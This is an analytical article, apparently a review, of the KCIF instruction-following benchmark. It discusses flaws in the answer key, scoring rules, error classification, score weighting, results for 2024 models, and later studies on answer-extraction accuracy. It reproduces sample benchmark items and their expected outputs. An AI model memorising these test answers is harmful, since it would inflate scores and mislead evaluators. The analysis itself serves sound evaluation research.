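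The same prompt has a smaller problem. If an option ends in a special character, the model should use the character before it, but in "124 %" that character is a space. The key uses the 4, which is sensible but one character further back than the instruction says. Murthy and colleagues' definition of this instruction also conflicts with the key. It refers to the last character of each incorrect option, while the key has five characters and so includes the one from the correct option.

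The instruction for reversed alternate case leaves out a different detail. The printed example uses a sentence about making a sandwich, which begins "Take some jelly" and ends "bread with a knife." The prompt asks the model to reverse the text and print the result in alternate case, starting with a capital. The beginning of the output depends on what counts as a position:

| Rule | Beginning of the output |
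|---|---|
| Only letters count | .EfInK a HtIw DaErB |
| Every character counts | .eFiNk a hTiW DaErB |
| Spaces count, but not the opening full stop | .EfInK A HtIw dAeRb |

The printed key matches the last row, so the other two outputs score zero. All three are reasonable readings of the prompt, which doesn't mention spaces or punctuation.

A program could also produce the printed key by putting the original sentence in alternate case, counting every character, and then reversing it, which is the opposite of the order in the prompt. For the answer "True", however, reversing first gives "EuRt", while reversing last gives "eUrT", which doesn't start with a capital. If the program reverses last, a model that followed the prompt exactly would fail every BoolQ question whose answer is "True". The sandwich example fits both procedures, so we can't tell from it how many of the instruction's 6,907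 items have a doubtful key.

The prompt for the circle question asks only for "a sorted list", but the expected output is written as a Python list, with square brackets and single quotation marks. A model that printed the four lengths in the right order, separated by commas, would have followed the instruction. Murthy and colleagues describe only basic clean-up before the comparison, such as removing spaces and quotation marks at either end of the output, and that wouldn't make the two versions match. Whether the plain list would be marked wrong depends on how the scoring program handles lists. Two instructions ask for lists, and together they account for 14,984 items, or about 18% of those to which an instruction applies.

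The counts for number formatting also seem not to match the printed wording. As printed, the formatting instruction should apply to fewer answers than the instruction to add one, which also covers dollar amounts and percentages. Yet Murthy and colleagues count 3,847 items for formatting and 2,462 for adding one. On PIQA, where the answers are mostly descriptions of actions, they count 553 for formatting and none for adding one. This may be because the program also reformats numbers inside longer answers, which the printed prompt excludes. The wording may also differ between datasets.

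None of these problems affects the simplest instructions. "IRON" is the only sensible way to print "iron" in capitals, and appending a given string is almost as unambiguous. Scores on those instructions are easier to interpret than scores on sorting or reversed alternate case, where a model may lose a point because the answer key is wrong.

### Adding a dataset or an instruction

The code for the 2024 paper *Evaluating the Instruction-following Abilities of Language Models using Knowledge Tasks* is public in an IBM repository of the same name. The repository has separate guidelines for adding datasets and instructions. After adding them, a researcher writes a short JSON configuration file that lists each dataset and the instructions to attach to it. The program `create_benchmark.py` reads the file and builds the prompts.

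The program derives the new answers from the existing key, so no one has to write them by hand. Suppose a new dataset contains a question with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and "iron" is correct. The expected outputs would be "IRON" for capitals, "nori" for reversal and "tnaz" for the last letters of all four options. The instruction to add one would leave "iron" unchanged.

A new instruction needs a rule that turns the answer or the options into one output, and a prompt that describes the rule completely. Writing the prompt is harder, as the missing detail about spaces shows. IBM lists test cases and support for more datasets as things still to add to the repository. Google Research published test cases for IFEval's checkers. For KCIF, a useful set would include numbers that sort differently by value and as text, and answers that contain spaces, end in punctuation or have an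 even number of letters.

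## How KCIF separates a wrong answer from an ignored instruction

KCIF's scoring program has one correct output for each prompt and, for about half of the prompts, a list of likely wrong outputs. It gives the point if the model's answer matches the correct output. If the answer doesn't match, comparing it with the wrong outputs can show why.

### From a reply to a point

Murthy and colleagues let each model reason before it answers, so the program first has to find the answer in the output. It takes the text after "Response:", a marker that every prompt requires and that more than 94% of outputs contained across all models and items. If the marker is missing, the program searches for other phrases that models tend to use, such as "the final answer is" or "the output is". A model that uses one of these instead has disobeyed part of the prompt, but it can still earn the point.

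The program then removes spaces and quotation marks from both ends of the answer and compares what is left with the expected string. This comparison must be case-sensitive. Some scoring programs for other tests convert everything to lower case first, which would make "desks" equal to "DeSkS" and hide whether the model followed the instruction. An answer also loses the point if a full stop is missing or if it includes the label, as in "B. DeSkS", because the prompt forbids the label.

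All models ran with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so removes most of the chance variation between runs. Replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. If a model reasons for longer than that, its reply is cut off before the answer and scores zero.

### Listing the wrong outputs in advance

To build the lists, Murthy and colleagues looked at a sample of real outputs and wrote down mistakes a model could plausibly make with each instruction. They sorted these into instruction-following errors and knowledge errors.

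An output is an instruction-following error if it is a label where the prompt asked for text, the unchanged text of any option, or a label combined with unchanged text. Each instruction also has its own errors. For example, the alternate-case prompt asks for a capital first letter, so an output that starts with a lower-case letter is an error.

An output is a knowledge error if it is the label or text of a wrong option, or what the instruction would produce from a wrong option. The program cleans up an output the same way before checking it against either list.

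For the Winogrande item about doors (A) and desks (B), where the correct output is "DeSkS", the definitions give these results:

| Output | Instruction-following error | Knowledge error |
|---|---|---|
| DeSkS | no (correct) | no (correct) |
| dEsKs | yes | no |
| desks | yes | no |
| B | yes | no |
| DoOrS | no | yes |
| dOoRs | yes | yes |
| doors | yes | yes |
| A | yes | yes |
| Reasoning that stops before any answer | unclassified | unclassified |

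The two classes overlap because a model can choose the wrong option and also ignore the instruction. A model that prints "A" or "dOoRs" has done both. The shares of the two kinds of error can therefore add up to more than the share of errors that the program can classify. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the program can classify 80 of them, 55 as instruction-following errors and 45 as knowledge errors. Then 55 + 45 − 80 = 20 errors are of both kinds, 35 are only instruction-following errors, and 25 are only knowledge errors.

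The method also works for numeric answers. In the MathQA question about the bridge, the right answer is 1250 and one of the wrong options is 1000. A model told to add one to the right answer should print 1251. A reply of 1250 is an instruction-following error, 1001 is a knowledge error, and 1000 is both.

This separation works less well when the options are close together. Suppose the instruction is to add one to the answer, the options are 4, 5, 6 and 7, and 4 is right. The expected output is 5, but a model that wrongly chose 5 and ignored the instruction would also print 5 and be marked correct. A model that prints 6 may have chosen 5 and added one, or chosen 6 and left it unchanged. The definitions count this reply as both a wrong answer and an ignored instruction, even though a model that chose 5 and added one did follow the instruction.

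### Errors that fit neither class

The program can classify about 80% of errors. Murthy and colleagues wanted the outputs on their lists to be rarely misclassified, and they accepted that the lists would miss mistakes nobody had foreseen. They suggest that a model with many unclassified errors is probably failing to follow instructions in more serious ways.

That is reasonable for a model that rambles or never gives an answer, but other causes produce unclassified errors too. A model that drops one letter when it reverses the butcher-shop answer has failed only at the operation. A reply that reaches the 1,024-token limit might have been correct with a higher limit. The scoring program may also fail to find a correct answer in a longer reply. (Researchers measured this kind of loss in 2025 and 2026.)

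The classes therefore don't cover all the reasons for losing a point. Knowledge errors mostly reflect missing knowledge, but they also include slips in reasoning. Instruction-following errors include both ignored instructions and failed attempts to follow them. The output "desks" looks like an ignored instruction, while "dEsKs" is clearly a failed attempt. In the 2024 version of their paper, Murthy and colleagues also describe models that applied an instruction incorrectly, such as by adding 0.1 when told to add one, or by printing only the string they should have appended to the answer.

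The lists exist for only three of the five categories of instruction: changing the letters of the right answer, changing its format, and adding one to it. In the Full version, these categories contain 46,860 of the 85,445 items to which an instruction applies, or 55%. The other 45% involve operations on the list of options, and for these the program only decides whether the output is correct. The 80% figure presumably refers to errors in the first three categories.

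For some of the list instructions, the knowledge errors would be easy to add. In the question about the perimeter of a sector of a circle, the model has to sort the four wrong options. If it thinks that 85.9 cm is right, it will print:

> ['81.6 cm', '90 cm', '92 cm', '95 cm']

A program could compute one such list for each wrong option. It couldn't do this for the two instructions that use every option, because their output is the same whichever option is right.

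### Splitting the score into knowledge and compliance

KCIF's exact-match score is a joint score, the share of items on which the answer is right and the model has carried out the instruction. Let $R$ mean that the model has the right answer under this prompt, and $C$ that it carries out the instruction. Leaving aside lucky matches and faults in the scorer, the joint score $J$ is

$$J = P(R)\times P(C\mid R)$$

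The second factor is conditional compliance, which is how often the model carries out the instruction when it has the right answer. A model that is right on 90% of items and complies on half of those has a joint score of 45%, the same as a model that is right on half of the items and complies on 90% of those.

To tell these models apart, we need to know how often each had the right answer. An obvious estimate is the baseline score $B$, the model's score when the prompt asks only for the answer text. Dividing the joint score by the baseline gives

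$$\frac{J}{B}=\frac{P(R)}{B}\times P(C\mid R)$$

This ratio equals conditional compliance only if $P(R)=B$, meaning that the model has the right answer under the new prompt as often as the baseline suggests. The attached instruction may interfere with answering the question, for example if the model uses up its tokens spelling a sentence backwards or loses track of the option it had chosen. $P(R)$ is then lower than $B$, and the ratio understates conditional compliance. The baseline may also understate the model's knowledge, because copying errors lower it too. $P(R)$ may then be higher than $B$, in which case the ratio overstates conditional compliance.

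GPT-4o's baseline score in Murthy and colleagues' results is 0.81, and its score on the instructions that change the letters of the answer is 0.32 lower, at 0.49. The ratio is 0.49 / 0.81, or about 0.60. If GPT-4o knew the answers equally often in both conditions, it carried out the instruction on about 60% of the items that it had right. The same joint score is compatible with other values:

| Share of right answers under the text-change prompts | Conditional compliance |
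|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.49 | 1.00 |

In the extreme case in the last row, the instructions make GPT-4o miss many questions it would otherwise get right, but it follows them perfectly whenever its answer is right. A request to print a word in capitals is unlikely to have that effect. A smaller drop in right answers is more plausible, especially on problems that need several steps of reasoning.

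The error classes can narrow the range, because they show which option the model chose under the same prompt. Let $I$ be the share of items with only an instruction-following error, such as "desks" or "B", and $U$ the share with an unclassified error. The model had the right answer on every item in $J$ and $I$, and perhaps on some of those in $U$. Conditional compliance therefore lies between these limits:

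$$\frac{J}{J+I+U}\;\le\;P(C\mid R)\;\le\;\frac{J}{J+I}$$

Suppose that of 100 outputs, 49 are correct, 25 have only an instruction-following error, 16 are built on a wrong option, and 10 are unclassified. The model had the right answer on between 74 and 84 items, depending on the unclassified outputs, so its conditional compliance is between 58% and 66%. This calculation doesn't need the baseline, but it does need the number of errors that fall in both classes, because the total for instruction-following errors includes some that are built on a wrong option.

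In tests published in October 2025 and July 2026, researchers instead counted failures only on questions that the model had already answered correctly without the instruction.

### Guessing and missing knowledge

So far, "having the right answer" has included lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with $m$ options per question, then

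$$P(R)=k+\frac{1-k}{m}$$

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will be right on about 80% of questions with two options, 68% with five, and 64% with ten. So 80% on Winogrande, which has two options, may reflect less knowledge than 70% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten.

Correct guesses also lower the count of knowledge errors. If a model correctly guesses "desks" but doesn't print it in alternate case, the program records only an instruction-following error, although the model didn't know the answer. The program therefore records knowledge errors for only about half of the two-option questions on which the model guesses, compared with about 90% of the ten-option questions.

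The ratio of the joint score to the baseline is less sensitive to this. If guesses are right equally often under both prompts, and the model follows the instruction equally well whether it knows the answer or guesses, the effect cancels out. But a model may guess differently when the wording of the prompt changes, even with greedy decoding, and this affects question-by-question comparisons of the two prompts. On two-option questions, the model that knows 60% of the answers gets 80% right in the baseline, including 20% by luck. If it guesses afresh under the new prompt, it will get half of those lucky ones wrong. That is one in eight of the questions it had right before, even if it follows the instruction perfectly and still knows the same answers.

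Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is a poor measure of instruction-following for models that lack the knowledge to answer the questions. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly can't have a joint score above 30% on instructions that depend on the right answer, however well it follows instructions. Researchers would need easier questions to test such a model fairly.

The limitation applies more to the joint score than to the outputs. A model that prints "DoOrS" has shown that it can follow the instruction, and the program detects this output. Adding the share of outputs like "DoOrS" to the share of outputs like "DeSkS" would measure compliance whether or not the model chose the right option. The two instructions that use every option already give a similar measure.

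The reverse problem is that a model with no knowledge can score surprisingly well by following instructions. A model that chose options at random but carried out every instruction perfectly would score 100% on the two instructions that use every option and about a third on most of the others, because so many questions have only two options. Its joint score would be about 45%, using the item counts for the Full version and treating every MMLU-Pro question as having ten options. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also scored 45%, the highest of the 16 models that Murthy and colleagues list for the Full version. Qwen2.5-72B certainly knows many of the answers, so it must have lost many points on instructions, but the score alone doesn't show this.

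### The overall score

Murthy and colleagues rank models by the mean of four scores. These are GPT-4o's results on the Lite version:

| Part | How it is computed | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match score | Every item has the same weight | 0.5065 |
| Instruction category score | Average within each of the five categories, then across categories | 0.5174 |
| Knowledge task score | Average within each of the five datasets, then across datasets | 0.5874 |
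| No-effect score | Average over items whose instruction should leave the answer unchanged | 0.6889 |

The overall score is

$$\frac{0.5065+0.5174+0.5874+0.6889}{4}\approx 0.575$$

The first three parts use the same items with different weights. Their definitions refer to all items, but the published figures show that the exact-match score leaves out items with no-effect instructions. On the Full version, the small open model Mistral-7B got 24.5% of the no-effect items right. These make up 23% of all items, so they alone would have contributed 0.056 to an average over all items, but Mistral-7B's exact-match score is only 0.048.

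The weights can make a large difference. In the Lite version, the instruction to add one applies to 402 items, less than 4% of those in the exact-match score. But it is the only instruction in its category, so it makes up a fifth of the instruction category score. If a model improves by ten percentage points on this instruction, its exact-match score rises by 0.4 points and its instruction category score by 2 points.

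MMLU-Pro, by contrast, supplies about 39% of the Lite items to which an instruction applies but counts for only a fifth of the knowledge task score. GPT-4o's knowledge task score is eight points above its exact-match score, as we would expect if MMLU-Pro were one of its weaker datasets.

The first three parts share their items, so a model's results on them aren't independent. In effect, three quarters of the overall score measures whether the model carries out instructions, and one quarter measures whether it leaves the answer unchanged when an instruction doesn't apply.

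A model can therefore earn points by ignoring instructions altogether. A model that always printed the unchanged answer text and was right 80% of the time would score about 0.80 on the no-effect items and close to zero on the other three parts, for an overall score of about 0.20. Phi-3-small, a Microsoft model, has almost the same overall score on the Lite version, 0.208, but its scores on the four parts, 0.156, 0.181, 0.192 and 0.303, clearly distinguish it from the hypothetical model. It followed some of the instructions and was often wrong on items where it only had to print the answer.

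Scores from different versions of the paper are not comparable either. In 2024, Murthy and colleagues ranked models by a stricter score that counted only text after "Response:", and the same version of GPT-4o got 0.516 overall. Its score later changed most on the no-effect items, rising from 0.532 to 0.689. Accepting other phrases probably explains some of this increase, but fewer than 6% of outputs lacked "Response:", so it is unlikely to explain all 16 points unless GPT-4o left it out much more often than the other models.

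## What KCIF found in models of 2024

Murthy and colleagues tested 19 models released in 2024. The smallest was Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with one billion parameters, and the largest of known size was Llama-3.1-405B. The 19 also included OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The five smallest models ran only on the Full version of the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-405B and the two OpenAI models only on the Lite version, so no single ranking covers all 19.

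GPT-4o came first on the Lite version, with an overall score of 57.5%. Qwen2.5-72B came first on the Full version, with 51.2%. In March 2026, the leaderboard that Murthy and colleagues publish with their code still listed no model newer than 2024, so these results describe that generation only. (Other researchers have since run similar tests on reasoning models.)

### Size and model family

The Llama and Qwen2.5 families each have several sizes, which makes them the best place to look for an effect of scale. These are their scores on the Full version:

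| Model | Instruction applies | Instruction has no effect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.5% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.5% | 24.0% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5% | 39.1% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.0% | 61.1% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.8% | 14.6% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.8% | 30.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 40.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.2% | 44.4% | 34.6% |
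| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.9% | 63.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 44.9% | 62.2% | 51.2% |

Larger models scored higher overall in both families, but size was a poor predictor of scores across families. Qwen2.5-32B beat Llama-3.1-70B with less than half the parameters, and five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters ranged from 10.2% (Mistral-7B) to 31.6% (Google's Gemma-2-9B).

Smaller models beat larger ones on some individual instructions, though the overall scores don't show this. Murthy and colleagues found steady improvement with size in the Llama family but not in the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-1.5B beat the 3B model at printing the label, printing the answer text and sorting the incorrect options. The 3B model beat both the 7B and the 14B models at appending a string to the answer. The 7B and 14B models almost certainly knew more of the answers, so they must have lost the points on the form of the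 output, perhaps by adding a space before the string, which the prompt forbids.

Most of the rise with size could still come from knowledge, because a joint score goes up when a model gets more answers right. At the top of the Lite ranking, though, Llama-3.1-405B scored 83% and GPT-4o 81% when they only had to print the label. Averaged over the five categories of attached instruction, Llama-3.1-405B scored 48.9% and GPT-4o 51.7%. A lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain why Llama-3.1-405B scored lower with instructions attached.

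Some rankings also depend on the version of the scoring program. GPT-4o-mini ranked above Llama-3.1-70B on the Lite version under the stricter scoring of 2024, but ranks below it on the later leaderboard. Between the two scoring versions, Gemma-2-9B's average over the five categories rose from 12.7% to 28.3%, while GPT-4o's rose by only two points.

### Printing the answer text instead of the label

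Models scored lower when they had to answer with the text of an option ("desks") instead of its letter ("B"), although this requires no extra knowledge. In 2024, Murthy and colleagues reported an average drop of about 20%. The table in their 2025 version shows a much smaller average drop, about 8 percentage points across 18 models. GPT-4o fell from 81% to 77%.

Reading the 20% as a relative drop rather than a drop in points doesn't explain it. Eight points is 20% of a label score of 40%, which would be a low average for a group whose best models scored about 80%. GPT-4o's relative drop is 5%.

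The table shows Qwen2.5-7B gaining 11 points when asked for the text, but Murthy and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that every model they ran on the Lite version lost points. The plus sign may be a misprint, or the Full version may have given a different result. If the gain were really a loss of 11 points, the average drop would change only slightly, to about 9 points.

Murthy and colleagues suggest that training may have over-fitted models to certain formats, making them worse at following instructions that call for a different one. The failures they saw included continuing to print labels, reasoning without giving a final answer, and leaving out the "Response:" marker. Only the first is clearly a failure to print text. Both baseline prompts ask for a final answer after the marker, so the other two can explain the gap only if they happened more often when the prompt asked for text.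 Copying errors in long answers also add to the gap.

### How much the attached instructions cost

The four instructions that change the letters of the answer were the hardest for the average model. It scored 42 points below its label score on them, compared with 32 to 35 points below it in the other four categories.

GPT-4o had a different pattern. It lost 32 points on instructions that change letters, 32 on adding one to a number, and 37 on formatting, which covers decimal places, numbers in words and appending a string. Its average over all five categories implies it scored about 58% on the two kinds of list operation, a loss of about 23 points.

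In the abstract of the May 2026 version, Murthy and colleagues report that scores drop by 40 to 50% relative to the label score for large and frontier models, and sometimes by more than 80% for small and medium ones. The two top-ranked models did somewhat better than the abstract suggests. GPT-4o's score fell by 36%, from 81% to 51.7%, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell by 37%.

Llama-3.1-405B fits the range, but its reported losses are inconsistent. The table gives an average loss of 34 points, while the losses it lists for the five categories average 41 points. The 34-point figure is probably right, since the model's category average on the leaderboard, 48.9%, is 34 points below its label score of 83%. That makes the relative drop 41%. A 41-point loss would make it 49%, at the other end of the range.

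The 2024 version of the paper gives lower numbers, from 10 to 40% for small and medium models and from 5 to 40% for the rest. Those must be percentage points, because a model that almost never carried out an instruction, such as Llama-3.2-1B, would have a relative drop close to 100%. The change from "5 to 40%" to "40 to 50%" is thus mostly a change of measure. (The earlier comparison also started from the answer-text score.)

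Relative drops are hard to interpret for the weakest models. A model that picked labels at random would score about 34% on the Full version. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 1.2% over the five categories. If its label score was near chance, it lost more than 95% of that score, but much of the score may have come from lucky guesses.

The choice of baseline also matters for GPT-4o. Dividing its score of 49% on the letter-changing instructions by its label score of 81% gives an estimate that it carried them out on 60% of the items it had right. Dividing by its answer-text score of 77% gives 64%, which is the better estimate because those instructions also require the model to print text.

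### Whether the baseline covers the same questions

A drop from 81% to 49% can be attributed to the instruction only if both scores come from the same questions, or at least equally hard ones. Most of the instructions that change letters meet this condition on the Full version. Capitals, alternate case, plain reversal and appending a string all apply to the same 7,867 questions as the baseline.

It doesn't hold for adding one. That instruction applies to 2,462 items, 1,500 from MathQA and 962 from MMLU-Pro. The baseline also includes BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande, which supply 54% of its questions and have only two options per question. Suppose a model gets 85% on those three datasets and 70% on MathQA and MMLU-Pro. Its baseline over all five is about 78%. If it then scores 46% on adding one, the table will show a loss of 32 points, of which 8 come from including the three two-option datasets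 in the baseline.

Restricting the baseline to MMLU-Pro wouldn't fully correct this. The instruction applies to all 150 sampled physics questions but only 11 of the sampled psychology questions, so even within MMLU-Pro it selects for subjects that involve calculation.

GPT-4o ran only on the Lite version, which has a further complication. The baseline uses 352 MathQA questions and 253 PIQA questions, but each attached instruction uses 150 from each dataset. Different instructions apparently use partly different samples, and the baseline covers them all. The effect is probably small for an instruction that draws on all five datasets, but it adds noise to every comparison.

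Murthy and colleagues also plotted each dataset's results against its answer-text score, which removes most of the problem. Scores on the add-one instruction still fell, and the relative drop looked larger on MathQA than on MMLU-Pro. So the loss is real, but the 32-point drop in the main table probably overstates it for GPT-4o.

For the two instructions that use every option, the comparison errs in the opposite direction and understates failure. These instructions don't depend on the right answer, so a model can score 100% however many questions it would otherwise get right. If its label score is 81%, subtracting its score on one of these instructions hides up to 19 points of failure. The plain score is more informative than the drop here.

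Small and medium models did about equally well on list operations that depend on the right answer and on those that don't. If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, they should have done much better on the operations that don't depend on the right answer. They evidently had trouble with the operations themselves, or with giving the result in the required form.

### What the wrong outputs looked like

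GPT-4o failed 51% of the items that asked it to change letters and 23% of those that asked only for the answer text. If the instruction to change letters didn't affect which option it chose, wrong answers account for at most 23 of every 51 failures on those items, and the instruction accounts for the rest, more than half.

In 2024, Murthy and colleagues tried to measure near misses, such as a dropped or added character in a copied option, with a second, looser score. It accepted an output if inserting, deleting or replacing at most two characters would turn it into the expected one. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B scored well this way on the adding-one and formatting instructions, but much worse on the strict measure. Murthy and colleagues concluded that the two models understood the instructions but failed to follow them precisely.

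That conclusion is doubtful for adding one, because the looser score also accepts outputs that ignore the instruction. If the right answer is 1250, the expected output is 1251, and an unchanged 1250 is only one edit away. The question about the price of salt is worse. The right answer is 12.5, so the expected output is 13.5, and the results are as follows:

| Output | Edits needed to reach 13.5 | Strict score | Looser score |
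|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 0 | passes | passes |
| 12.5 (right option, unchanged) | 1 | fails | passes |
| 12.6, 12.1, 12.4 or 12.7 (wrong option, unchanged) | 2 | fails | passes |

A model could pass by printing any one of the five options and nothing else. A high looser score on this instruction therefore doesn't distinguish a model that understood the request but made a mistake from one that ignored it.

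The looser score allows only two edits, so it still rejects most answers that should have changed letter case but didn't. Turning "desks" into "DeSkS", for example, takes three edits. Large and frontier models had smaller gaps between the two scores, which Murthy and colleagues take as a sign that these models follow instructions more precisely.

### Not following and not being able

The main objection to KCIF is that some of its instructions test spelling, since an answer with one wrong letter scores the same as one that ignores the instruction.

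Spelling is harder for a language model than it looks because software replaces each token in a prompt with an identifying number before the model processes it. If "desks" is a single token, its number doesn't show that the word has five letters or that the third is an "s". The model has to learn such facts indirectly, for example from text in which people spell out, hyphenate or misspell words.

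To print "DeSkS", a model has to recall the five letters in order, make every second one lower case, and build the result from several short tokens, since few texts contain that string. Reversing "pieces" is similar, because "seceip" is not a word and the model can't produce it by reversing whole tokens. Capitalizing a word is easier because many texts contain both "iron" and "IRON", so a model can learn that the two go together without working through the letters. Appending a fixed string doesn't involve the letters of the answer.

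Six of the 13 attached instructions require a model to find or rearrange individual characters: one alternates the case of letters, one reverses text, one does both, and three build a string from the last characters of options. These six account for 54% of the items in the Full version to which an instruction applies (46,242 of 85,445). More than half of the exact-match score therefore depends at least partly on this skill, although naming the last letter of "Megan" is much easier than reversing a sentence.

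The results for PIQA fit the objection. Murthy and colleagues found that models had more trouble changing letters on PIQA than on other datasets, and they think the long answers are probably the reason. A model that gets each character right 99% of the time will print a five-letter answer correctly about 95% of the time, but the 150-character sentence about paint only 22% of the time. If models were simply ignoring the instruction, we would not expect them to fail more often on longer answers. The human testers also made mistakes on these items, even though they were not ignoring the instruction.

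Still, a model may be able to get around this difficulty, because KCIF prompts it to think step by step. It can write the sentence one letter at a time and then copy the letters in reverse order. For the paint sentence this would take roughly 300 tokens, well within the limit of 1,024. A model that could have succeeded this way but tried to write the reversed sentence directly had the ability and didn't use it, so its failure is harder to classify as either not following the instruction or being unable to carry it out.

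### Instructions that need no spelling

If spelling explained the whole loss, models should do well on instructions that don't require it. GPT-4o lost 4 points and the average model about 8 on the simplest of these, printing the answer text. Copying errors may account for part of even this small loss.

Adding one is a better test in one respect, because a model that can work out the length of a bridge from a walking speed can also add one to the result. Yet GPT-4o lost as many points on this instruction as on those that change letters. However, the choice of questions distorts this comparison.

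GPT-4o's largest known loss, 37 points, was on formatting, which also requires no spelling of unfamiliar strings. Here the answer key may be at fault for some items. The prompt for writing numbers in words gives "thirty-two" as its example, which doesn't settle whether 1250 should be "one thousand two hundred fifty" or "one thousand two hundred and fifty". These items make up 370 of the 1,970 formatting items in the Lite version. Even if GPT-4o failed every one of them because of the key, it would have scored only about 54% on the rest:

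$$\frac{0.44\times 1970}{1600}\approx 0.54$$

This is 23 points below its answer-text score, so number words can't explain the whole loss. The rest comes from some mix of decimal places, where the answer key is also questionable, and appending a string, but the category score doesn't separate the two.

The no-effect instructions seem to provide the strongest evidence against the objection, since the model only has to print the answer text unchanged. Murthy and colleagues reported drops of 5 to 20% on these items in models of every size. The largest drops came from reversed alternate case, but they acknowledge in a footnote that this instruction partly applies to numbers.

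Those disputed items matter a good deal. In the Lite version there are 433 of them among 3,285 no-effect items, and GPT-4o got 68.9% of the whole set right. If it failed all 433, its score on the others would be

$$\frac{0.689\times 3285}{3285-433}\approx 0.79$$

This is slightly above GPT-4o's answer-text score of 77%. GPT-4o probably didn't fail every disputed item, but its no-effect score alone doesn't show that irrelevant instructions distracted it.

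The evidence for distraction is stronger for Qwen2.5-72B. It got 57.7% of the no-effect items right. Even if it failed every disputed item, it scored at most about 66% on the rest, compared with a label score of about 80%. That gap of at least 14 points is well above the 8 points the average model lost when printing text, so distraction probably explains some of it.

The spelling objection weakens KCIF's claim about "simple" instructions but does not refute it. Models of 2024 probably lost many of their points on reversal and alternate case because they handled individual letters badly. The losses on formatting and, for some models, on no-effect items need another explanation, and a flawed answer key explains only some of them.

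KCIF has no prompt that gives the model the answer text and asks only for the operation, such as writing "desks" in alternate case. Such a prompt would separate the two causes directly. A model that failed it would be unable to do the operation reliably. If a model passed but then printed "desks" unchanged when that word was the answer to a Winogrande question, neither spelling nor knowledge could explain the lost point.

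## 2025 to 2026: how much of the loss comes from the scorer

A reply that ends "the most probable answer may be C" gives a clear answer, but a program that searches only for "Answer: C" will mark it wrong. Some of the points that models seem to lose on format may therefore come from correct answers that the program failed to extract. Researchers can check this by having people score the same replies. The studies below mostly use plain multiple-choice questions with no attached instruction, so their results apply directly to ordinary accuracy scores and less directly to KCIF.

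### Comparing programs with human readers

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU with 5,700 questions. It used four kinds of prompt. The first gave only the question and its options. The second added an instruction to answer exactly as "Answer: [label]". The third asked for reasoning followed by an answer in that format, and the fourth gave five examples.

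They also extracted the answers in three ways. The first was closed-set scoring of the first token. The second tried 18 search patterns in turn, such as "correct answer is" followed by a letter. The third used xFinder, a pair of language models (0.5 and 8 billion parameters) that other researchers had trained to find the chosen option in a reply.

Four people then labelled 1,000 replies, 250 for each kind of prompt, without seeing the answer key. They recorded which option the model had chosen, or that it had given no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

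$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which two readers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. These are the results, multiplied by 100:

| Reader compared with people | Question only | "Answer: [label]" | Reasoning, then "Answer: [label]" | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 74.7 | 94.1 | not possible | 90.4 |
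| Search patterns | 90.7 | 97.9 | 84.3 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8 billion | 95.8 | 98.4 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion | 94.8 | 98.4 | 90.3 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

If the four letters are about equally common, chance agreement is 25%. A kappa of 84.3 then means the patterns extracted the same answer as the people for about 88% of replies, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.843 ≈ 0.88. With the format request and no reasoning, agreement was about 98%. Both prompts contained the same request for "Answer: [label]", so the patterns did worse with reasoning because the replies changed, not because the models had no format to follow.

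The effect on accuracy was smaller. These are averages for the eight models on all 5,700 questions:

| Prompt | Accuracy, search patterns | Accuracy, xFinder | Replies that no pattern matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 57.8% | 59.7% | 5.5% |
| "Answer: [label]" | 57.7% | 58.0% | 0.6% |
| Reasoning, then "Answer: [label]" | 57.6% | 60.3% | 8.2% |
| Five examples | 60.3% | 60.7% | 0.8% |

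Asking for reasoning instead of the label alone added 2.3 points when xFinder judged the answers, but made no difference when search patterns did. The patterns also lowered some models' scores more than others'. On the reasoning prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.6 points lower with patterns than with xFinder, while Llama-3.2-1B scored 6.1 points lower.

Still, most of the unmatched replies don't seem to have contained right answers. On the reasoning prompt, 8.2% of replies matched no pattern, but switching to xFinder raised accuracy by only 2.7 points. If the two methods agreed on the other replies, about a third of the unmatched ones were right.

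The human labels support the same conclusion. People found no valid answer in 29 of the 250 replies with reasoning. Eleven of these contradicted themselves, ten hit the 512-token limit, seven didn't fit the question or its options, and one was a refusal. With the format request and no reasoning, people found only five invalid replies. So when a program can't find a valid answer in a small model's reply, a person often can't either. Losses of two or three points are also far smaller than the 32 to 42 points that models lost on KCIF's attached instructions.

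### Extractors that answer the question themselves

xFinder agreed with people more often than the patterns did, but it had faults of its own. Its commonest error was to report an option where people had found no valid answer. In one reply, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies of this kind, whose reasoning supports one option and whose conclusion names another. The larger xFinder model flagged 1.9% of them as invalid. It did little better on another 1,000 replies that argued for several options at once, flagging 10.9%.

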